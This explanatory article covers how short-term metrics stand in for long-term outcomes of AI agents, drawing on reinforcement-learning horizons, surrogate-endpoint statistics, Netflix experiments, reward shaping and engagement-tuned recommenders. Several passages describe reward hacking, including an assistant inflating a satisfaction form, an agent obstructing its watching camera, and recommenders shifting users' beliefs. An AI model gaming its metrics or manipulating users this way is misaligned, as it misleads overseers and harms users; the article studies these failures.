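# Short-term metrics as stand-ins for the long-term outcomes of AI agents

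## Why are agents judged by short-term metrics, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent carries out a task through a sequence of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next. Examples include a program that repairs a company's software and a recommender system that picks one video after another for the same viewer. The people who build and deploy agents usually care about long-term outcomes, such as whether other engineers can still maintain the software a year from now, or whether the viewer keeps the subscription and is glad of it. The results they can measure come much sooner, such as whether the software passes its tests today or whether the viewer clicks. A score that is available soon after an action is a short-term metric. A proxy is any measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

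Agents can also learn from such scores. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer attaches a number, the reward, to what the agent does, and the training procedure makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. How much "lead to" takes in depends on the horizon, that is, how far ahead consequences count. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, ordinary RL searches for the behaviour with the highest expected value of

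r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the last step, T. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. If T is 1, or γ is 0, only r₁ remains and each action stands or falls by its immediate score, an arrangement that researchers call myopic training. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, uses the same quantity to separate two ways of training language models. When developers tune a model on human preferences in the traditional way, it gives one response to one prompt and the episode ends, so T is 1. For an agent T is larger, and what it does at one step affects what it meets at the next.

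### What the metrics measure, and what people do with them

Some short-term metrics are milestones, such as a passed test, a finished subtask or a better interim result. For example, in *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), an agent working on a long research task receives a proxy score between 0 and 1 for the quality of what it has produced so far. Its reward at each step is any improvement on its previous best score. A separate final evaluation takes place only after the agent submits its work. The two evaluations may rank the same work differently, so an agent can keep earning rewards for improving work that the final evaluation ranks low.

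User approval metrics, such as star ratings and choices between two responses, record a person's opinion at the moment they are asked. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that current methods for training conversational AI rely heavily on such signals and can miss cumulative effects, such as users losing skills they stop practising.

The remaining kind is near-term behaviour, such as clicks, comments and return visits, which a company can log without asking anyone. Online platforms usually use these measures. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is a change to a ranking algorithm. The platform has seven days of clicks, likes and return visits, and wants to know how many people will use the service daily six months later. They add that a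 similar problem may exist for chatbots when a company adjusts the model or its standing instructions.

The harm a poor metric can do depends on how it is used. A misleading number in a report gives readers a false belief about the agent but doesn't change the agent. When developers use the metric to choose between versions, it affects what users get. Developers commonly make this choice with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares them. Even then, they are only choosing among a few candidates that people proposed. Training relies far more on the metric, because the procedure searches a very large space of behaviour for whatever raises the number, including behaviour nobody had thought of.

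A metric can therefore work well in one use and fail in another. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that might find that engagement at seven days and at 60 days moved together in its past experiments. A team trying to raise the seven-day figure could then send every user a notification every seventh day, and the old relationship would no longer hold. In that example people exploit the metric, but a training procedure can produce the same kind of trick without anyone intending it.

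In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) simulate a produce wholesaler whose buying is done by a language model over 90 days. Some customers who receive short deliveries order less for weeks afterwards. In an early attempt, they trained a model only to reorder onions each day and scored each morning's decision by itself. The scores went up, but the value of the business over the full 90 days went down. The score took too little account of the minimum-order fee shared by products on the same truck, the risk that stock would spoil the following week, and the cash shared by all purchases. It favoured large orders of one item, some of which the warehouse had to refuse. Bansal and colleagues give no figure for the loss in their account of this trial, and the wholesaler is simulated, so the result is better evidence for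 the mechanism than for how often it occurs. Agents without such training also struggle with delayed consequences. Of 16 frontier models that ran the same business, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

### Why developers seldom use the outcome itself

The most obvious reason for using short-term metrics is that long-term outcomes take too long to observe. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical platform experiment lasts between three days and three months, while companies track the outcomes they care about quarterly or yearly. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. All participants agreed that it would be infeasible to routinely run tests long enough to observe the outcome directly.

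Product teams call the result they ultimately want to improve their "north star" metric. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes such metrics as often noisy and slow to react. Waiting longer would not remove the noise, because a small product change may affect how many people still use the product next year, yet that effect is hard to detect among everything else that changes people's habits. Teams therefore look for a proxy that responds quickly. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects movements in the long-term metric.

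Long-term outcomes are also hard to attribute to individual actions. In the standard set-up in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how RL for language models assigns credit to individual actions, an agent may act over dozens of turns and receive one reward at the end, for success or failure. If a fifty-turn job fails, the final reward of zero doesn't show which turn caused the failure. The problem is extreme in recommender systems. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, estimate that a recommendation policy can go on affecting a user's satisfaction over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions. The long-term effect of any single recommendation is often tiny compared with the differences in how users immediately respond to it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being,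 argues that because well-being is delayed and hard to observe at scale, developers train chatbots on more plentiful signals, such as engagement or helpfulness.

Sometimes people also disagree about what the outcome should be. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has meanwhile eased her worries about her health, she may end up sincerely satisfied with habits that would have horrified her at the start. More months of data would not settle whether the assistant did well, because that depends on whether it should be judged by Alice's original preferences or her later ones.

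### Quick fixes and durable fixes

A small example with invented numbers makes the effect of the horizon exact. An assistant looks after the computers in an office, and every day it handles the day's faults with either a quick fix or a durable one. A quick fix scores 10 today and lowers the score of every later day by 1, because patched faults come back. A durable fix scores 8 and has no later cost. An assistant that always chooses the quick fix earns 10 on the first day, 9 on the second, and 1 on the tenth. The totals depend on when one stops counting:

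| Days counted | Always quick | Always durable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 34 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 45 | 48 |
| 10 | 55 | 80 |

The quick fix scores higher in tests of up to four days, the two fixes tie at five days, and the durable fix scores higher from six days on. Every daily score in the shorter tests is accurate, but those tests end before the quick fix's drawbacks appear.

The best plan for ten days uses durable fixes for the first eight days and quick fixes for the last two. A quick fix earns 2 points more than a durable one on the day itself but loses 1 point for each day that remains, so choosing it gains 2 points on day ten, 1 on day nine and none on day eight. The plan scores 83 points (64 from the first eight days, then 10 and 9), which is 3 more than using durable fixes every day. Those 3 points exist only because the scoring stops after day ten. If the office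 opens again on day eleven, it will still have the faults that the quick fixes left. Even an agent that earns the highest possible ten-day score will therefore neglect what happens afterward.

The same arithmetic shows that a test may need to be longer than the agent's horizon. An agent that counts today and the next three days already prefers the durable fix, because it weighs a gain of 2 against a loss of 3. A test that compares the two habits must run for six days before it favors the durable fix, because most of the losses from the quick fixes made in its last days come after it ends. Shorter tests may mislead in this way less often in practice than the example suggests, since most participants in the workshop on platform experiments did not consider a change of sign between short-run and long-run effects a prevalent concern.

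Mladenov and colleagues built a similar model of a recommender system. "Chocolate" items attract more immediate engagement than "Kale" items but wear down the user's satisfaction, while Kale builds it up. As in the office, the best policy mixes the two, recommending Kale when satisfaction is low and Chocolate once it is high enough. The long-run values of Chocolate and Kale differed only slightly at every level of satisfaction. After the researchers added noise, an RL agent's value estimates for the two became practically indistinguishable at all but the highest levels, and the agent learned very poor policies. An agent with a long horizon can in principle account for later harm, but it may still fail to learn about that harm from its data.

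### An action that only raises later scores

Suppose that once a day, alongside either fix, the assistant can also make the default answers more flattering on the satisfaction form that staff fill in. The time this takes lowers today's score by 1 point, but the change raises every later recorded score by 2 without making anything in the office work better.

An agent that learns from one day's score never adjusts the form, because doing so only loses it 1 point. If the agent also counts one later day, it gives up 1 point and gets back 2, so it makes the adjustment. Over ten days, an agent that maximises the recorded total follows the 83-point plan and adjusts the form on each of the first nine days. Its recorded total is 164 points, but 90 of those are false, so the real total is 74.

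That is still more than the 55 that the one-day agent delivers, so with these numbers the longer horizon does more good than harm. But if the adjustment loses 4 points and adds 5 to every later score, the agent uses it on the same nine days and the real total drops to 47. Which horizon is better for the office depends on how many points manipulation loses and how many it adds to later scores, and a developer will seldom know either in advance.

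When an agent neglects later costs, its scores are accurate but leave out the later damage. When an agent manipulates later scores, those scores are counted but no longer reliable. This second failure is a form of reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as getting a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The paper calls reward hacking multi-step when it depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. In one of the paper's test environments, a simple grid world, the agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can first obstruct the camera that watches it and then score twice.

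Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested an action much like adjusting the form. In their game, one choice loses half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. Simple learners that counted only the present step almost never took it, although this changed under some training set-ups. They were concerned about recommender systems, which can make their click predictions more accurate either by getting better at prediction or by changing users until they are easier to predict. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) similarly argues that a system which maximises long-term engagement can gain by shifting users' opinions. Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example. Showing conspiracy theories to a man called Bob earns −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, and +100 each time after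 that, because he has become a believer. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on.

As these cases show, a longer horizon makes an agent account for later harms, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate later scores. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users in unwanted ways. Their clickbait example, unlike Bob's case, shows the problem with a short horizon. Clickbait is the best choice for a recommender that counts only one step, but a poor one for a recommender that counts enough steps for the user's loss of trust to show.

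A short horizon does not prevent manipulation that fits inside one action. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. A longer horizon accounts only for costs that later scores record. If the staff who suffer most from recurring faults stop filling in the form, their problems will not be counted, however many days the scores cover.

Some of these failures are also easier to notice than others. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that manipulative behaviour over a long horizon will probably be harder to detect and measure. In the office example, the assistant that always chose the quick fix scores 1 on the tenth day, so anyone who has waited that long can see the decline. The assistant that adjusted the form scores 27 that day, but 18 of those points are false.

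## When can a short-term metric replace the long-term outcome?

A metric that misses later problems, as the daily score did in the quick-fix example, may still be good enough to answer some questions. Statisticians worked out when a metric is good enough, mainly for clinical trials, where a drug's effect on survival can take years to appear and doctors look at something quicker, such as tumour size. Statisticians call the quick measure a surrogate when they use it to infer a treatment's effect on the later outcome. The treatment is the change being tested, such as a drug or a new version of an agent.

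### Prentice's criterion

The usual starting point is a criterion that the statistician R. L. Prentice published in 1989. Write W for the treatment a person receives, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Then S is a valid surrogate if, among people with the same S, knowing W gives no further help in predicting Y:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Tumour shrinkage can replace the long-term outcome in a drug trial only if patients whose tumours shrank by the same amount have the same prospects, whether or not they took the drug. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) states this criterion but also holds constant any characteristics people had before treatment began.

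The criterion can fail because the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings partly through social and other skills that test scores don't capture. The criterion can also fail when something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose tumours often shrink without treatment in otherwise healthy patients. Among patients whose tumours shrank, those who took the drug will then include a larger share of frail people than those who didn't, so they will die sooner on average even if the drug does no harm.

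Neither problem necessarily weakens the correlation between surrogate and outcome, so a strong correlation is not enough to show that the surrogate can replace the outcome. Prentice's criterion also applies to a specific pairing of treatment and surrogate. Tumour size might be a valid surrogate for one drug and a bad one for another. The same is true of a click or a passed test when developers compare different kinds of change to an agent.

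### A surrogate that improved while patients died

The standard warning comes from cardiology. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and doctors in the 1980s had drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this suppression, the short-term metric, would prevent sudden deaths. Its researchers first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned only those whose irregular beats it suppressed to continue the drug or take a placebo.

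After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the summary of the final results in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Two-thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive at one year, compared with 95% on placebo. It concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

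Someone who had only the heartbeat recordings would have approved the drugs. The recordings were accurate, but the drugs affected survival through a mechanism that the recordings did not show, so a longer series of them would have led to the same decision. The trial did not identify that mechanism.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since made the opposite mistake with the same trial. It says they extended the result from a narrow group of patients, who had recently had a heart attack and had frequent extra beats, to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. A surrogate's failure in one population is a reason to check it in another, but does not prove that it fails there too.

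### The same reversal in a support agent

A short-term metric can rise, and remain a good sign in every individual case, while the long-term outcome gets worse. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company's AI agent handles support tickets. The short-term metric is whether the agent closes a ticket within a day, and the long-term outcome is whether the customer's problem is gone 90 days later.

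The old agent closes 50% of tickets within a day. After 90 days, the fault is gone for 90% of the closed tickets and for 60% of those left open, some of which staff deal with later. The overall rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. A new agent closes 70% of tickets within a day. If the 90% and 60% rates still applied, the company should expect 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. But the fault is gone after 90 days for only 70% of the tickets the new agent closes.

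| | Closed in a day | Fault gone: closed tickets | Fault gone: open tickets | Fault gone: all tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| New agent, forecast | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| New agent, actual | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67% |

The forecast was a gain of 6 percentage points, but the result is a loss of 8. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: the treatment raises the surrogate, and a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The new agent's tickets look normal on their own, because closed tickets still do better than open ones, at 70% against 60%. The problem appears only when an analyst compares closed tickets across the two agents and finds 90% for the old agent and 70% for the new one, when Prentice's criterion requires the two rates to be equal.

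The extra closures can account for the whole loss. Suppose that, out of 100 tickets, the new agent closes the same 50 as the old one, equally well, plus 20 that the old agent would have left open. It closes those 20 by suggesting a restart that hides the fault for a few days. Only 4 of them end well, whereas 12 would have if they had been left open, because staff would have come back to them. That difference of 8 tickets is the drop from 75 to 67.

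The forecast would have been less misleading if the quality of closures had declined less. If the new agent closes 70% of tickets, it beats the old one as long as more than about 81.4% of those closures hold up. Between 81.4% and 90%, the forecast overstates the benefit but is still right that the new agent is better. So a surrogate that fails Prentice's criterion can still help a developer choose between versions if its error is smaller than the difference the developer is trying to detect.

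### Forecasting the outcome from several metrics

One remedy is to measure more. The surrogate index that Athey and colleagues propose combines several short-term metrics into a single forecast of the outcome. It needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment in which some people receive the treatment and others do not, with short-term metrics for everyone but no long-term outcomes yet. The second is an older set of records that holds both the short-term metrics and the long-term outcomes, but need not say who received the treatment. From the older records the analyst estimates the average outcome for each combination of short-term results s and prior characteristics x:

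μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term metrics, based on past records. The analyst calculates it for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages with and without the treatment. In the simplest, linear case, this takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose that in past records each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point rise. If smaller classes raise scores by 4 points in mathematics and 2 in reading, the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

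For the estimate to equal the true average effect, three assumptions have to hold:

- Unconfoundedness: in the experiment, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared anyway, once the analyst allows for prior characteristics. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: the whole set of short-term metrics together satisfies Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same short-term results and the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in the older records as in the experiment.

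Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work on surrogates assumed comparability without stating it. In the support example, comparability fails along with surrogacy, because the older records contain only the old agent's tickets, and a closed ticket indicated a better outcome in those records.

Extra metrics help because they capture more of the ways a treatment affects the outcome. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked tended to be interested and often bought. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest, so the past relation between clicks and purchases overstates its effect on purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, since people tricked into clicking tend to leave. The support company could also record whether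 the customer writes again within a week.

Deciding whether there are enough metrics still takes judgement. Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone cannot show whether the assumptions hold, because no one in them has treatment, surrogates and outcome all recorded. To test surrogacy, someone has to wait for the outcome at least once. If the assumptions are false, the calculation still correctly measures the treatment's effect on the forecast. In the support example, the treatment does raise the forecast by 6 points, but the forecast no longer tracks the faults.

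Athey and colleagues ran such a test with nine years of data from a job-training programme in four parts of California. They set aside the long-term outcomes for one place, Riverside, and the record of who had been in the programme for the other three. They then built an index from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data and used it to estimate the programme's nine-year effect on employment in Riverside. The estimate was close to the effect in the full data. Its standard error, a measure of random uncertainty, was 35% smaller because the index leaves out later changes in employment that the first six quarters could not predict. A surrogate can therefore give a more precise estimate than the long-term outcome, as well as a quicker one, when its assumptions hold. But all the data came from the same programme in the same state, which makes comparability easier to believe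 than it would be elsewhere. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results across many studies.

### Where substitution worked: 200 tests at Netflix

The largest published check on a digital product comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 past A/B tests of the algorithms that personalise what subscribers see. The tests had 1,098 arms in total, where an arm is one version that a group of subscribers received. For every arm, the researchers knew the effect on a daily measure averaged over 63 days. They asked what Netflix would have decided from a surrogate index that used only the first 14 days of the same measure.

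The two readings led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Most changes have no detectable effect, however, so much of that agreement comes easily. About 79% of the 63-day readings showed no significant effect, and a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed with them that often. (The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms. Taken at face value, a gap of 7.5 points between the two shares would limit agreement to 92.5%, a little below the reported figure.)

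Of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant benefit at 63 days. These made up 65% of all the arms with a significant benefit at that point. None of the arms selected using the index turned out to be significantly harmful, so the errors were mostly beneficial arms that were missed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for these errors by running about 53% more tests, while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could raise capacity by up to 300%. Their calculation assumes that the extra tests cost little and that the ideas tested are as good as before.

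Several things made this a favourable setting for the surrogate. It was the early part of the outcome itself. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent. The changes were all of one kind, and the researchers fitted the index to data from either the same subscribers before the test or a similar test. Sixty-three days is short compared with the quarterly or yearly outcomes that companies say they care about, and neither measure would have caught a harm that appeared after six months. The researchers calculated the index after the tests had finished, so no team had tried to raise it.

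Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought well of early readings of the same measure, but expected them to do badly in some cases. Some outcomes have no early version, such as the share of people who use a service in a given month when the test lasts less than a month. Others are rare single events, such as booking a trip, for which a company needs separate signs of intent. Early revenue can mislead when it comes at the expense of engagement on a platform, because that may reduce later revenue. Participants also expected early readings to do badly for new products and radical changes to old ones, where comparability is hardest to defend.

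Netflix's later practice fits this list. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to build a new proxy metric. Netflix chose these tests because they resembled the future tests it wanted the metric to inform, which were attempts to raise engagement through changes within the product. The researchers compared launch rules by the gains each would have brought in those past tests. Netflix then adopted the metric and has calculated it for 257 tests.

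This approach uses each past experiment as one data point to test whether changes that raised the proxy also raised the outcome. Medical statisticians do the same across trials, and *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends their method to surrogate indices, on the principle that a surrogate needs evaluation before it replaces the outcome. The support company would need to compare many versions of the agent. Comparing tickets within one version would show only that closed tickets have better outcomes, which was also true of the harmful version. A company can also keep revising its forecast as partial outcomes arrive, as Spotify does with podcasts in Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues' *Impatient Bandits* (2025).

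### Why the relation breaks when an agent learns from the metric

A record of past experiments covers only the kinds of change that people tried. A simple model shows why that matters once a developer trains an agent to raise the metric. Let q stand for the quality of an agent's work and g for the amount of gaming, meaning anything that raises the metric without doing the work. Suppose that

metric = q + g
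outcome = q − g/2

The developer has tested fifty versions of the agent, with quality ranging from 40 to 60. None of them gamed the metric, because nobody had built them to, so g was zero in every test and the metric and outcome were equal and perfectly correlated. The developer now trains a version to raise the metric. It has a quality of 50 and 30 points of gaming, so its metric is 80 and its outcome is 35. Based on the past tests, the developer would have forecast an outcome of 80. Another fifty tests of the same kind would have increased the developer's confidence in that forecast without making it more accurate, because g would still have been zero in all of them.

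How much the trained agent games the metric depends on how hard it is to raise the score by gaming compared with improving quality. If gaming is easier, training will tend to find it, since a point gained either way earns the same reward. The weekly notifications that one workshop participant imagined would break a past relation between the metric and the long-term outcome in the same way. Larger tasks may allow more gaming, since reward hacking by coding agents increased with program size in *SpecBench* (2026).

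Training an agent on a short-term metric moves it out of the population in which the analyst estimated the surrogate index, and toward behavior for which the metric's relation to the long-term outcome is weakest. A developer can check whether the metric still predicts that outcome by waiting to see the outcome in a sample of the trained agent's own cases. The result holds for that version of the agent, and more training on the same metric can make it out of date.

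The Netflix result does not apply to an agent that learns from a 14-day index. The 200 tests compared versions that people had designed for other reasons, so they provide no evidence about what would happen if an agent were trained on the index.

### Milestone rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Developers have good reason to reward an agent before the end of a task. If the agent is rewarded only for succeeding at a long task, it has nothing to learn from until it succeeds. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "reward shaping" for adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent, and they have known for decades that it can go wrong.

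*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early example. Its agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

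Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gains the agent 2 points and a step back still loses it 1, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discount and no time limit, it scores more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Milestone bonuses have the same flaw if the agent keeps them after undoing the milestone. A coding agent that receives 5 points whenever a failing test passes, and loses nothing when the test fails again, can keep gaining points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same line of code.

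The repair is to take the bonus back when the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave it an exact form. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s that the agent can be in, with higher numbers for states that look closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

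F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that an agent's best behaviour is then the same with the extra reward as without it.

The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards with their discounts add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain, however long the run. If the potential of every final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Adding the same constant to the value of every possible behaviour doesn't change their ranking, and a nearly optimal behaviour remains nearly optimal.

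In Klassen's bicycle problem, the potential rises by 3 with each position nearer the goal. A step forward then earns an extra 3 points and a step back loses 3, so going forward and back still loses 2 points overall, as it did before the extra reward was added. The extra rewards also cancel when later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, for example, moving from a state with a potential of 0 to a milestone with a potential of 10 earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and undoing it at the next step loses 10. That loss comes a step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. A single step in a loop can earn extra reward, but looping can't raise the total, a point *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses because people sometimes claim that a loop produces no extra reward at any step.

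Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, potential differences are the only extra rewards of this kind that are safe in every environment. Any other scheme may lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, rewarding each milestone only once stops the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which path the agent prefers. Suppose finishing a job is worth 1 point. A direct approach succeeds 90% of the time, and an approach that passes through a milestone succeeds 70% of the time. With a one-time bonus of 0.3 for the milestone, the second approach earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 on average against 0.9 for the first, so training favours the approach that fails more often. The paper considers bonuses given at every step more directly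 harmful, since an agent can earn more of them by delaying the end of the task.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the condition on final states is the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length, and the guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. But the condition means that an agent that reaches four of five milestones and then runs out of time must lose all the reward it received for those four. A developer may sensibly let it keep that reward because partial work seems worth something, but doing so changes the goal, and the theorem no longer applies.

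A poor potential still slows learning, so designers try to find a good one. Klassen observes that the ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. In a grid where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, such an estimate rises with each flag and accounts for the distance to the goal. The ideal potential therefore resembles the surrogate index, which also forecasts the final result from the situation so far. An agent can gain by exploiting errors in the index when it replaces the outcome, but it gains nothing in the end from exploiting errors in a potential, because the differences cancel and its result still depends on the final reward.

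Reward shaping cannot make a short-term metric stand in for a long-term outcome, because it does not change which behaviour is best under the final reward the developer has chosen. If the episode ends when a program passes its tests, the best behaviour with or without shaping is whatever best passes the tests, regardless of how hard the program is to maintain a year later.

### Milestones in the training of language-model agents

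Recent work on language models uses milestones mainly to help agents finish long tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) detects them from changes that the environment reports. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a milestone is an event such as picking up an object or heating it. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it is a move to a page that brings the agent closer to the right product. The method needs no human labels, but it depends on tasks with visible intermediate stages and final success that is easy to check.

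*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) measured how much rewarding milestones improves agents' results. Its agents build prediction models for tasks that award bronze, silver and gold medals, as data-science competitions do. One version of the reward gave credit only for correct format and for reaching the gold level. The other also gave credit for milestones such as producing a valid submission file and reaching lower performance levels. An agent based on the language model Qwen3-30B won a medal on 27.3% of tasks with the milestones and 13.6% without them. Its share of valid submissions was 100% with the milestones and 86.4% without them.

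The medal rate doubled, but the number of tasks was small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that there were 22 tasks and that the agent won six medals with milestones and three without. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, milestones raised the medal rate from 18.2% to 22.7% but lowered the share of tasks on which the agent beat the median competitor from 31.8% to 27.3%, a difference of one task in each case. The reward used for comparison was also unusually sparse, since it gave no credit for a silver medal. The experiment supports the idea that milestones help an agent learn a task it would otherwise rarely complete. It compares results only at submission, so it provides no evidence about whether the models would keep working well in use.

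How often to reward an agent during a task is an open question. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calls it critical and compares four schemes on a travel-planning task: frequent rewards, somewhat rarer ones, a reward for success alone, and a schedule that begins with frequent rewards and gradually withdraws them. The fourth scheme is attractive in principle because it guides the agent early in training but rewards only success in the final stage.

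Choosing the milestones is difficult too. *MileGPO* (2026) finds that passing through a state that appears in successful runs is not always reliable progress, and that two states equally far from the goal can have very different chances of reaching it. For example, an agent on the right product page and an agent on a similar but wrong page may be the same number of clicks from a purchase. *PGPO* (2026) comes closer to the 1999 idea. It estimates a state's potential from the results of a group of runs that passed through it, and credits each step with the change in potential. The original theorem covers fixed potentials added to the reward, so it does not automatically apply to estimates that enter the training calculation in another way.

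*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that, outside the protected form, each added reward gives the agent something more to exploit. It cites researchers who traced much of this exploitation to adding up the scores of individual reasoning steps. An agent can raise the total by producing more steps that score well, whether or not they advance the solution. The researchers instead valued each position by the lowest score still to come, so that padding could not make up for a bad step, and the exploitation fell substantially.

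## What happened when recommender systems were tuned to immediate engagement?

Companies have trained recommender systems on short-term metrics for longer, and on more people, than any other kind of agent. A social media feed usually ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, which in simplified form is

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(comment) + …

Here P(click) is the estimated probability that this user will click on this post, and each weight w sets how much a reaction counts. Platforms call any such reaction engagement, including the time someone spends watching an item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and research institutions. It explains that platforms use engagement both in the ranking formula and in the A/B tests that help them decide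 whether to launch a new formula. Those tests typically run for one or two weeks. Many teams also keep a holdout group, which goes without the new features for six to twelve months so that the team can see slower effects.

Engagement this week may be a poor predictor of retention (whether people keep choosing to use the service). Retention may in turn be a poor measure of welfare, since people can keep using something that does them no good or that they would rather see less of. Welfare has no single measure, and the studies below use several, including what users say they want to see, their well-being and their hostility to political opponents. A company can correct a poor forecast of retention by running longer experiments, but if retention is a poor measure of welfare, those experiments will only make the company better at keeping people.

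### Learned ad blindness at Google

Showing more ads on a page of search results immediately brings in more clicks. But people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, while good ads may teach them to pay more attention. In a made-up example, extra ads raise total clicks by 4% immediately, but learned blindness eventually makes users 6% less likely to click. The company ends up with about 2% fewer clicks than it started with (1.04 × 0.94 ≈ 0.98), although a short test would have shown a gain.

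Running the same test for longer is not enough, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect, which drifts with the season and with other changes to the system. They found it basically impossible to correct for that drift with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment. After showing the two groups different ads for several months, they showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking during this "post-period" had to come from how the earlier months had changed the users. In the invented example, the group that had seen extra ads would now click 6% less often on identical ads.

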